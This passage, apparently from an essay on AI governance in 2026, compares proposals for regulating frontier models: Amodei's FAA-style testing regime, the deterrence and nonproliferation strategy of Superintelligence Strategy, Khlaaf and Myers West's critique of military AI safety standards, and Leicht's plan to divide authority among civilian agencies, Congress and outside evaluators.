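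Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, proposes a stronger system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the civilian agency that regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could make the other three worse

The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only for one of these four reasons and with safeguards against political favouritism. This might have given officials an alternative to export law that June. It would also give the state the power Sacks objects to. Amodei isn't a neutral judge, since Sacks accuses him of wanting rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei answers that his proposals burden frontier companies more than smaller ones.

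These events don't settle whether to regulate AI early through civilian bodies, because no country had leading AI developers, an established civilian regulator with legal powers, and a model as alarming as Mythos. The US had the developers and the model but no such regulator. Britain had skilled civilian testers but no frontier AI law and little power over American companies. The EU has an AI law and a civilian AI Office, but most frontier developers are American. Even a successful regulator might not restrain the state's own use of AI, since governments regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while building large nuclear arsenals.

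### Did safety advocates invite security control?

Some critics blame safety advocates for making governments want AI. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (January 2025) argues that their warnings had inspired the creation of OpenAI and were now persuading Western governments that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, suggests that such warnings partly explain why Pete Hegseth was so aggressive towards Anthropic.

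There is something to this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI with nuclear weapons at length and call a "national security lens" the most effective way to approach it. Their strategy has three parts:

- **Deterrence:** a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.
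- **Nonproliferation:** governments keep track of advanced chips much as they do uranium, and make sure that terrorists can't get hold of model weights.
- **Competitiveness:** states make AI chips at home and adopt AI in their armed forces.

This is a securitizing move, and it gives much of the work to intelligence, military and export officials. Amodei compares AI to aircraft, which suggests a civilian regulator instead, although he thinks the most powerful systems may eventually resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials".

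Not everyone in AI safety sees state control as the outcome to avoid, and a few advocates even considered encouraging it. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes publicising the case for state control as one of the few "levers" available, because fewer developers would mean fewer chances of a disaster. It leaves open whether doing so would be wise.

Even so, these warnings probably didn't cause the events of 2026. Trump's officials had heard them for years and mostly rejected them. They also ignored some of the security advice. For example, they let Nvidia sell better chips to China when Amodei wanted tighter controls. Hegseth had a simpler reason to want Claude, since he had praised its abilities, and the White House changed course once Mythos showed how well a model could hack.

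*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes a different criticism, about how safe military AI has to be rather than who controls releases. It starts with the ideas of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate a technology's risks and society should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over that decision from society, using a supposed arms race and speculative talk of extinction to justify rapid military adoption.

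They also object to what these groups call safety testing. Under the strictest level of one engineering standard, a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Red-teaming a chatbot produces no comparable figure, so a model could pass its tests without anyone knowing how often it would misidentify a target.

Hegseth's later demand for new models within 30 days of their release fits this criticism well, since it leaves very little time for careful engineering. But in that dispute, Anthropic, a company that often warns of catastrophe, said its model was too unreliable for autonomous killing. There is therefore better evidence that talk of an arms race lowers standards than that talk of extinction does.

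### Leicht's plan for dividing authority

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects security agencies to gain power over AI even with civilian rules in place, and he wants to make them share that power.

He would keep civilian agencies involved within the executive branch, because Congress can still correct what they do. He also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, including those who work on defence projects with AI developers. For incidents, he points to the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but doesn't regulate airlines.

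He wants Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act soon, even if waiting would produce a better law. His cautionary example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress rushed through after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which gave the executive more power. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some lawmakers were already attacking the White House's "ad-hoc" AI strategy in August.

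Leicht would also give some authority to evaluators outside government. If they become better than the NSA at testing models, officials can no longer argue that only the security agencies can do it competently. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, told Axios that she also wants third-party audits, backed by legal liability. She would test each company's most capable models about every three months, because tests just before a launch are likely to be rushed.

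Leicht thinks that safety advocates and people who want faster AI progress could both support this plan, since both distrust a powerful security state. The plan also doesn't depend on the doubtful claim that early civilian rules prevent security control. The outside evaluators are probably the easiest part to start with, but the White House accord doesn't create them. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. While the NSA's threshold stays classified, no outside evaluator can check whether the agency has designated the right models, so this part of the plan may also need an act of Congress.
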